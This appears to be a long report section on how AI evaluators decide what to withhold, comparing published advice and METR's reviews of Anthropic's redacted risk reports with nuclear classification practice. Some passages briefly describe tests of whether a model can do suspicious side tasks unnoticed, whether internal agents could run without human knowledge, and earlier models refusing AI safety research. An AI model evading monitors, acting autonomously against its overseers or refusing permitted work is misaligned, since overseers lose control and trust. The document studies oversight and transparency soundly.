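The department tests its classifiers by having them read sample passages, choose a level and cite the topic that supports it. It graded 2,679 of these tests in five years, and its inspectors also visit each site every four years to check a sample of real documents. The review doesn't give the pass rate for the tests or the error rates from the visits. The tests could be especially useful for improving guides. If many trained people cite the wrong topic for the same passage, the topic is probably badly worded, and its author could fix it without waiting for the guide's next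 review.

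## Published advice on what AI evaluators should withhold

An Energy Department reviewer who is unsure about a sentence can look up the topic in a classification guide. AI evaluators have nothing so detailed, but several groups have published advice on what to include in a report and what to leave out. Much of it is about biology, where even the test questions can be dangerous.

### Three tiers for biology evaluations

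The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from March 2025, looks most like a classification guide. The Forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After discussions with experts, it divided the contents of a biology evaluation into three reporting tiers, each with its own audience. In the table, (R) marks a topic whose tier may change depending on the evaluation's results.

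| Tier | Audience | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; high-level evaluation methods; methods of public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; models tested (R); example tasks (R); method of analysis (R); main findings (R); results on public benchmarks; limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, outside facilitators | Fully specified threat models (R); in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results (R); high-level model enhancements (R) |
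| 3. Private | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies | Specific model vulnerabilities (R); training data; private datasets |

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. A threat model describes who might do harm, by what means, and how an AI model could help them.

The tiers often split one subject by level of detail, as the nuclear rules do. The public can learn that a benchmark tested whether a model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, how accurate the model was, and whether the evaluators rate the risk as medium or high. Trusted experts can also see the full design and a detailed interpretation of the results. Public reports on benchmarks should include one sample question without dangerous details, such as the name of a virus.

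The Forum wanted to be cautious, so it advised evaluators to share information more widely only when they have "high confidence" that it won't create an information hazard (a risk that arises from the spread of true information) or draw attention to a way of doing harm. American officials, by contrast, are supposed to leave new information unclassified when they have significant doubt about whether it needs to be classified.

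Eight of the 18 items are results-dependent, and footnotes add two more. Depending on the results, evaluators may also withhold the exact branch of biology or describe the participants only in general terms. The advice on naming the tested model shows how hard such items are to apply. The Forum recommends naming the model if the results wouldn't help anyone significantly increase biological risks, or if the model is already public, since outside security experts can then work on the problem. But it advises against naming a model if the results reveal a vulnerability that could significantly increase those risks. An evaluator who finds such a vulnerability in a public model therefore gets conflicting advice.

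Some experts argued that a company should publish more in every category when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the results probably contain less information that could do harm. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, evaluators may publish little beyond the overall risk level, though a sudden drop in detail can reveal the result.

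The experts also disagreed about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it software tools or training it further. Readers need to know about elicitation because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. But a description of what worked could help someone misuse the model. Many experts wanted companies to publish their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough agreement, so the Forum put the methods in Tier 2 as "model enhancements". It suggested that companies could still publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or a general principle such as the use of tools.

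That compromise is sensible, but the wording is inconsistent. The tier table puts "high-level" enhancements in Tier 2, while a footnote suggests that high-level descriptions may be suitable for the public. A defense guide would have had two entries, one for the hours and general approach and another for the details.

The advice sets an end date only for withholding specific vulnerabilities. Evaluators may share these more widely once the developer has patched the model, or after a preset time such as 12 months. This resembles how a defense guide pairs an event with a latest date. However, outsiders may struggle to verify that a patch works. Waiting may not reduce the risk either, because if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, people can keep running an unpatched copy indefinitely.

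The Forum gives reasons for most of its choices, but some of them combine safety concerns with commercial ones. It recommends keeping training data private because of possible misuse, unwanted attention and "proprietary concerns". Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but American officials keep that reason separate from classification. If evaluators use one label for both safety and commercial reasons, readers can't tell which applied.

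### STREAM and attestations

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, approached the problem from the reader's side. They listed what an outsider needs to know in order to judge a benchmark on chemical or biological abilities, and revised the list after hearing from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The resulting standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

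| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test is about, which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and what a sample question and answer look like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are and of what kind, who wrote the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers |
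| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and what happened under different test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or what other comparison the evaluators used and why |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, predictions for the near future, how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

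A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting the criterion in full. McCaslin and colleagues avoided vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, because a company could satisfy them without telling readers anything useful. They also had five people grade two recent model reports with a draft of the standard, then clarified its wording. American officials could use the same exercise to find badly worded lines in a classification guide.

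The standard's sample text for the criteria includes an invented example of how to publish a dangerous question so that readers learn roughly how demanding the test is without learning how to do the task. The question asks for a way to enhance some characteristic of a pathogen, with both the characteristic and the pathogen blacked out. Readers can still see that a good answer has to include laboratory procedures and a way of checking that they worked. In the sample answer, a gap labeled as about 600 words replaces four steps, and a note puts the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

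A developer doesn't lose points for omitting sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and says so in the model report. The independent party then provides an **attestation**, a published statement about the details it has seen. A good attestation would tell readers whether those details support the public claims. McCaslin and colleagues ask only for an attestation "relevant to this information", so an institute could perhaps comply by confirming that it had received a file. They are more specific about elicitation, asking the outside party to vouch that the testers' work was rigorous. For details of how to get around a model's safeguards, the developer need only share them with at least one outside party.

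The advice gives three examples of hazardous information: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and little-known details about particular pathogens. The list isn't meant to be complete, and a developer may use an attestation for anything else if it reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest. This lets developers withhold information about dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also leaves them to decide what counts as a danger.

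An attestation can give readers the kind of assurance that the independent committee on spent nuclear fuel gave about its own report, but a developer writing about its own model needs someone else to provide that assurance. The institute needs enough time and expertise to check the details, and it may be reluctant to criticize a company that could refuse it access to the next model.

The standard conflicts with the Forum's tiers on elicitation. To earn full credit, a developer has to publish its prompt design, its compute limits and the data used for any extra training. The Forum would keep most of that from the public. A developer can probably satisfy both by giving the details to an institute and publishing the attestation.

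### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) grades the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard, and were among the most detailed available. Two analysts graded most of the benchmarks independently, the three authors resolved disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. All three authors had helped write the standard, so they weren't neutral about what a report should contain.

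They found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven. Individual benchmarks usually scored much lower than this combined total. One benchmark in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. The best results for Claude and Gemini were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19.

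Some of the missing information could hardly have helped an attacker. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human scores from published papers and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others, though on one test the experts had answered a harder version. This comparison used only public information and would have changed how readers understood the results.

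OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. The test's creators later ran both models on a harder version that required finding every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. The creators recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have known about the recommendation. But a warning that the easier version might hide differences between models would not have revealed anything dangerous.

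Other omissions are harder to interpret because the reports don't give a reason for each one. None of the reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the specific evidence that would have led to a different conclusion. The Claude report mentioned a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't show whether the questions required planning or just recalling facts. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have wanted to avoid helping attackers, protect commercial secrets, or keep test questions out of training data.

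All three companies belong to the Forum, whose brief, issued shortly before these reports appeared, had recommended publishing a redacted sample question. The brief was preliminary and the companies may already have planned their reports, but voluntary advice clearly didn't settle the matter. The comparison is more than a year old and covers only three reports. Even in 2025, it reported an impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

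### Advice from government evaluators

*What information should AI evaluators share?* is a 2026 post from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry. It is part of a series by members of an international network of government evaluators that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

The Canadian paper recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, an evaluator should explain the test's purpose and method, which model it covered, how far readers can trust the results, and any conflicts of interest. A single score isn't enough. For example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might be expected to get anywhere from 74 to 89 percent on similar questions, so a rival that gets 87 may not be better.

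The post then names three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding:

- **Dangerous datasets**, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons. The evaluator can instead describe how experts made and checked the dataset, and perhaps publish some artificial examples.
- **Methods of defeating safeguards.** The evaluator can send these to the developer or a government institute and give the public a general description of the tests.
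- **Questions that future models might learn from.** If a developer trains a model on published test questions, a high score no longer shows how the model would do on new ones. Evaluators call this contamination.

Secrecy that protects a test from contamination should end at a different time from secrecy that protects the public. Once evaluators retire a test, they no longer need to protect its questions from contamination, but instructions for making a weapon would still be dangerous. ISED sets no end date for either kind of secrecy. It warns that evaluators may have to withhold a large share of a test, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

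ISED treats the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers as separate audiences. It also tells evaluators to consider what readers could infer from a public description of an attack on a model's safeguards. Officials do the same for the radar when they ask what an opponent could calculate from a harmless-looking distance. But ISED doesn't identify which combinations of facts would reveal a method, so each evaluator has to find them.

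*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. It is narrower than the network's other guidance because it covers only automated tests. It leaves out uplift studies and attempts to defeat safeguards, which probably produce some of the most sensitive notes.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks (AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and describes its aim as making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. One of the draft's three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. ISED also directs evaluators to a report template from the center,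 and approves of templates as long as they stay flexible. A template can remind an evaluator to include details such as the model's version, but someone still has to decide who may read them.

A newer draft on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Evaluators can use the comment period to ask for federal advice on protecting the details of such studies.

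### An evaluator's rules for itself

SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, often before their release, has published the principles it follows. It treats material as an information hazard if it appears in the BioTIER refusal set, which, as its name suggests, collects biological requests that a model should refuse. It may also decide by consulting people from universities, civil society and government, with or without checking the set. The refusal set resembles a classification guide because an evaluator can check it before seeing any results, while consultation is closer to case-by-case redaction.

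Developers can read SecureBio's reports before publication and point out confidential business information for removal, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". This rule resembles the Defense Department's ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment. It has the same weakness, because a failed safeguard may be both a business secret and an unfavorable finding. SecureBio controls the analysis and writing of its reports, so it would presumably make the final decision.

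When SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions. That goes further than the GAO's standard note on sanitized audits, which describes the omissions but not their effect on the findings. SecureBio also publishes corrections to its reports and keeps a dated record of changes to its principles.

SecureBio withholds some information from developers as well as the public. It shares certain test questions with no one, doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests, and reports only summary scores so that companies can't train a model for specific tasks. The Frontier Model Forum includes developers among the few who may see private datasets. A defense guide has a separate column for dissemination, so it can show that a government may know a fact and a developer may not, which is hard to show with three ranked tiers.

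### Testing the advice against a real guide

Four careful evaluators could follow the published advice and release four different versions of the same result. Suppose a model's score on a biology benchmark rises from 40 to 70 percent when the testers let it use a gene-design program. The Forum's advice would probably allow a company to publish that the model used tools, but not the program's name. Under that advice, the scores could count as either a public finding or a detailed result. Under STREAM, the company would publish everything or obtain an attestation. ISED would favor publication unless the details could help someone misuse the model. SecureBio normally discloses the tools it used, but would withhold the program's name if it judged the name hazardous.

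The next table shows which features of a good classification guide appear in the same four sources. It omits the NIST drafts because they cover how to run and report evaluations, not how to sort information by audience.

| Feature | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | ISED | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific topics | Partly: 18 kinds of information, some very broad | Detailed on what to publish; only examples of what to withhold | No: three broad kinds of material | Partly: the refusal set |
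| One level per topic | No: many depend on results, and some may go in either of two tiers | No: publish, or omit with an attestation | No: evaluators choose the audience | No: several ways to restrict material |
| Stated harm | Partly: often just "information hazards" | In general terms | Yes, for each kind: misuse or contamination | In general terms |
| Expiry | For vulnerabilities only | No | No | No |
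| Accountable approver | No | Partly: an outside party attests, but the developer decides what to omit | No | Partly: SecureBio decides, but names no official |
| Open wording | Partly: for example, hours spent on elicitation | Yes: sample text, including a redacted question | Partly: describe how experts made the dataset | Partly: a note on whether cuts affect the conclusions |

These sources have different purposes, so a "no" isn't always a fault. McCaslin and colleagues wanted better reports, and fixed secrecy levels might have led companies to publish fewer details. Fixed levels may also be premature when models change every few months. That rapid change helped persuade the Pentagon's AI center to prefer shared principles to a single guide. The Forum and ISED have supplied something like those principles, but an evaluator still has to work out which facts in a particular test are dangerous.

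The lack of an approver is harder to excuse. Under the Forum's tiers, a developer that tests its own model decides whether a bad result is dangerous enough to move out of the public report. The result would also embarrass the developer, which doesn't have to record whether it moved the result because of the danger or the embarrassment.

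## How AI evaluation reports are redacted in practice

A developer that cuts material from its public report, including a bad result, can let an outsider read the full text and comment on the cuts. Anthropic has several times given this access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR's reviews are probably the fullest public record of what an AI developer withholds and why, though they mostly cover one company, which volunteered for them.

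The reviews cover Anthropic's risk reports, not its system cards. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Besides information about the models' abilities, the risk reports include details of how the company trains and uses its models, so commercial secrets come up more often than in a biology evaluation.

METR had already redacted parts of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist about the model, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can learn from this short list roughly what they are missing, but not whether each item was dangerous or only commercially sensitive.

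### Four criteria for judging a redaction

Anthropic's first sabotage risk report covered its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft showing the proposed redactions and replacement text, and asked it to comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same criteria to the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

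| Criterion | What METR asked | Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Fairly little: details of training and data filtering, differences between models, the status of internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | Do the published reasons fit? | Yes | Mostly, but two labels could be more exact |
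| Balance | Do the redactions balance Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes | Yes, though part of one passage could come out at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the redactions matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | Two sets of details mattered to METR's assessment | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

In the pilot report, Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred. METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that the report had no unmarked cuts like those General Groves's reviewers made in the Smyth Report.

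Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons covered the redacted material, but its own explanation was almost entirely that the missing details would plausibly have helped competitors. The review doesn't break down the redactions by reason, so readers can't tell how much of the missing text was dangerous.

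The most important redactions concerned how far Opus 4 had advanced on the previous model. Anthropic argued in part that ability had not jumped dramatically. Its evidence included an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. METR accepted that the estimate should stay private, but recommended that Anthropic summarize what it had removed. The final report then stated that Anthropic had shared such an estimate, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

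METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. Readers therefore had to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic's compute estimates because it could not verify them directly.

Taken literally, the fourth criterion covers only redactions that bear on METR's disagreements with a report. But a withheld passage can matter just as much when it is the reason a reviewer agrees, so it was sensible of METR to report these redactions anyway.

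Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted it to confirm, for example that no training had silently reduced a relevant ability. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by publication, and found no substantial inconsistencies. When METR asked for more detail about one answer, on how training had affected the model's written reasoning, Anthropic investigated, found that the answer might be wrong, and revised parts of its public report.

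### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

In a footnote, Anthropic labeled four of the five redactions "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR read the redacted passages and mostly accepted the labels. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and it would have labeled the fifth "public safety and operational security reasons".

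By METR's account, four of the five redactions were made for commercial reasons and the fifth was partly for safety. Operational security usually means protecting an organization's own systems and routines, so the fifth passage presumably contained something that could help someone attack Anthropic. Such an attack might eventually harm the public too, but readers should know that the company was also protecting itself.

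Readers learn more from even these brief labels than from an entry such as 1.4(a) in a defense guide. But the labels give only a category, so a reader who sees "intellectual property protection" learns nothing about the subject of the missing passage, and a rival who guessed the subject would not necessarily learn anything useful.

METR thought that publishing any of the passages would disadvantage Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It made an exception for some of the information in one passage, as it had in its February review of the first draft. Anthropic revised the report after seeing that review, but METR repeated the exception in March, so Anthropic had apparently still withheld the information.

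Counting redactions misses anything Anthropic never put in the draft. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, and some of the answers changed its opinion. For example, the report stated that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that Anthropic had not analyzed why. Anthropic then privately told METR something about the cause, and METR dropped the objection. Readers of the review know that an explanation exists but not what it is. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this kind of information out.

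METR sometimes published answers it had received privately. In one experiment, Anthropic had tested how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported, and METR included this in its review. The correction made the model look less dangerous, but METR also took it as a sign that other experiments might have undiscovered problems.

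A report can also withhold a lot without any visible redactions. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found no specific redactions that the company wanted it to comment on. But the section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey, and it only summarized them. An outsider who counted only visible redactions would have rated this section as more open than the Opus 4.6 report.

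Anthropic could also redact METR's review, or veto it entirely, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's scale and training differed from its predecessor's, and reported the change. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

### METR's rules for its own staff

METR has something similar to a classification guide, but it governs what employees may say and share. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organization. Only the researchers directly involved receive information about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to the model by a code name such as "playful-panda". METR shares information about its own tasks and methods more widely inside the organization and eventually publishes much of it.

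Staff begin the names of documents and chat channels with the level, much as an army engineer marks a paragraph. The policy also provides standard answers to sensitive questions, guidance on difficult cases, and examples of permitted and forbidden statements. An employee may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks, but should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a certain ability, because such a blanket statement could reveal what METR had seen in private.

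The policy warns against confirming that METR does not have access to something, because a denial gives away information by exclusion. For example, reporters might ask whether METR is testing a new model from any of four companies. If METR denies three and declines to comment on the fourth, the reporters can infer that it is testing the fourth company's model.

These rules contain the open wording and specific examples that most published advice for evaluators lacks. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, which it could use to find where the rules are unclear. What a developer may remove from METR's reports depends on its agreement with METR, not on these rules.

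### The redaction summary statement

In early 2026, METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It studied whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the company which private facts it could disclose, and then wrote one public report on all four.

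METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a redaction summary statement. In it, METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR calls a statement with a reservation "qualified", as financial auditors do when they can approve a company's accounts only in part. The statement is a kind of attestation, and it addresses what readers most need to know about a missing passage, which is whether the passage would change the conclusion.

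The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information. If one had withdrawn because of a bad result, readers would not have learned of the result or even that the company had taken part. The redaction summary statement could cover only the companies that stayed.

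Companies could also redact or anonymize any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgment. It did not mention the removal of several interesting supporting details. METR needed to stay on good terms with the companies, so it objected only to redactions that seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the risk.

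The statement doesn't separate safety reasons from commercial ones, so a reader may learn that a redaction doesn't affect the conclusion, but not whether the redaction protects the public, a trade secret or a company's reputation. Protecting the company's reputation is hard to rule out as a reason when an evaluator avoids unflattering claims.

### How Anthropic checked its August 2026 report

In its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacts text that it expects would increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Technical employees and some outside reviewers see the full text, and Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

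Only the commercial ground explicitly mentions the benefit of publication. Under the literal wording, a tiny increase in the risk of misuse would justify removing a passage that the public badly needed. The American rules for nuclear secrets are more balanced because they make officials consider public discussion and education as well as the harm.

Anthropic also had an AI model check a draft of its August 14, 2026 risk report for excessive redactions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model first disclosed that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and rated the section it reviewed as candid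 and largely faithful.

The review also contained three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One concerned an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full. The model rated the incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. It concluded that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version instead of removing the passage.

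Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the other two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report without an account of the incident. The Next Web gives no reason for the redaction, so readers of its article can't tell whether the incident involved a dangerous method, a commercial secret or an embarrassment.

A model can search far more internal messages in 24 minutes than an outside reviewer could read, so it may find omissions that nobody would notice from the draft alone. But Anthropic trained the model and chose what to do with its advice. A similar check would be more convincing if an outside reviewer ran it and decided which of the results to publish.

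METR staff also reviewed the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions, and the three reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had said in March that it hoped to move away from general vetoes, but this review began under older terms.

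### The November 2026 assessment

In its next, much larger project at Anthropic, METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

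METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the terms for redaction. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In the Opus 4.6 review, by contrast, METR had found that five redactions made little difference to its conclusions.

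METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and the notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. This is more useful than saying only that some material is missing, because readers can see which kinds of evidence support the conclusions and ask for a particular item. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to protect. Manley saw the same difficulty in the first nuclear guide.

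The published figures give some idea of how much the hidden evidence matters. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
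|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A multiplier of 1.1 means progress has hardly changed, while 2.9 means it has nearly tripled. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. The index alone can't settle the question, so METR's confidence must rest partly on evidence that readers can't see. But METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. The hidden evidence may therefore be less decisive than an outsider would imagine.

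The redactions also affect forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR reported no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public summary of the Nth Country Experiment had a similar gap.

Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". The motive could be commercial, because competitors might copy methods that Anthropic had paid to develop. It could also be safety, because faster progress everywhere would leave less time to deal with the risks. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

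Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

A classification guide would make Anthropic treat the two reasons separately. One redacted chart might show a training method that halves the cost of building a model, and another might show how many experiments the average researcher runs in a week. The first could save a rival months of work, so an official could describe the harm and estimate how long it would last. A rival might learn very little from the second, and the company would have trouble explaining how publishing it would endanger anyone.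 The company could still withhold the second chart, but would have to label it a business secret.

American officials are not allowed to classify a fact in order to hold back competitors. An AI developer can't simply adopt that rule, because the same fact may both help a competitor and increase the danger. But the developer could state what harm it expects from publishing the fact and let a reviewer with access to the evidence report whether that explanation is plausible.

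### What the private August report added

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and its findings show how much wording can matter. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

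The number two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public sentence would conclude that the company was below two, but might not realize how close it was.

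METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

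The public sentence was probably accurate, but it hid the company's uncertainty. The safety case for hiding it seems weak, since knowing that the estimate is close to two would not help anyone build a weapon and would give a competitor very little technical advantage. The underlying measurements could be more valuable to a competitor, but Anthropic could have withheld those and still published something like "our best estimate is slightly below two, and the true figure may be above it".

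Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the policy threshold. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### Nuclear tests of AI models

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, already has classification guides when it tests an AI model. It has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic says that it doesn't publish the results, and that, to protect sensitive nuclear information, the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

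METR had to ask Anthropic what it could publish. In the nuclear tests, the government controls the details, and the developer doesn't see most of them. They are kept secret for national security, not to protect Anthropic's commercial interests.

Nuclear evaluation results are hard to publish because a grade can be as revealing as an answer. If an official marks a model's detailed description of a weapon part correct and publishes the grade, anyone who can get the same description from the model knows it is reliable. A would-be bomb maker could learn how far to trust the model even from a total such as "18 of 20 design questions correct."

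The agency can still share useful information in a safer form. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency on a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about topics like nuclear energy or medicine. The agency supplied a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with the company's staff. Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in early tests. The public learned about the safeguard, but not how much the models knew about weapons.

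Existing guides make secrecy more consistent, but they don't guarantee an informative public report. A broad conclusion, such as whether a model gives a beginner significant help, might be safe to release even if every question and grade has to stay secret.

### The cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government about the weaknesses before the announcement.

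The statement is useful despite these omissions. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. An engineer who runs a bank's network can act on this without knowing how the attacks work, but can't tell which of the bank's older systems to replace first without the names of the algorithms.

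The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). The confirmation gave the public some independent assurance without revealing the methods.

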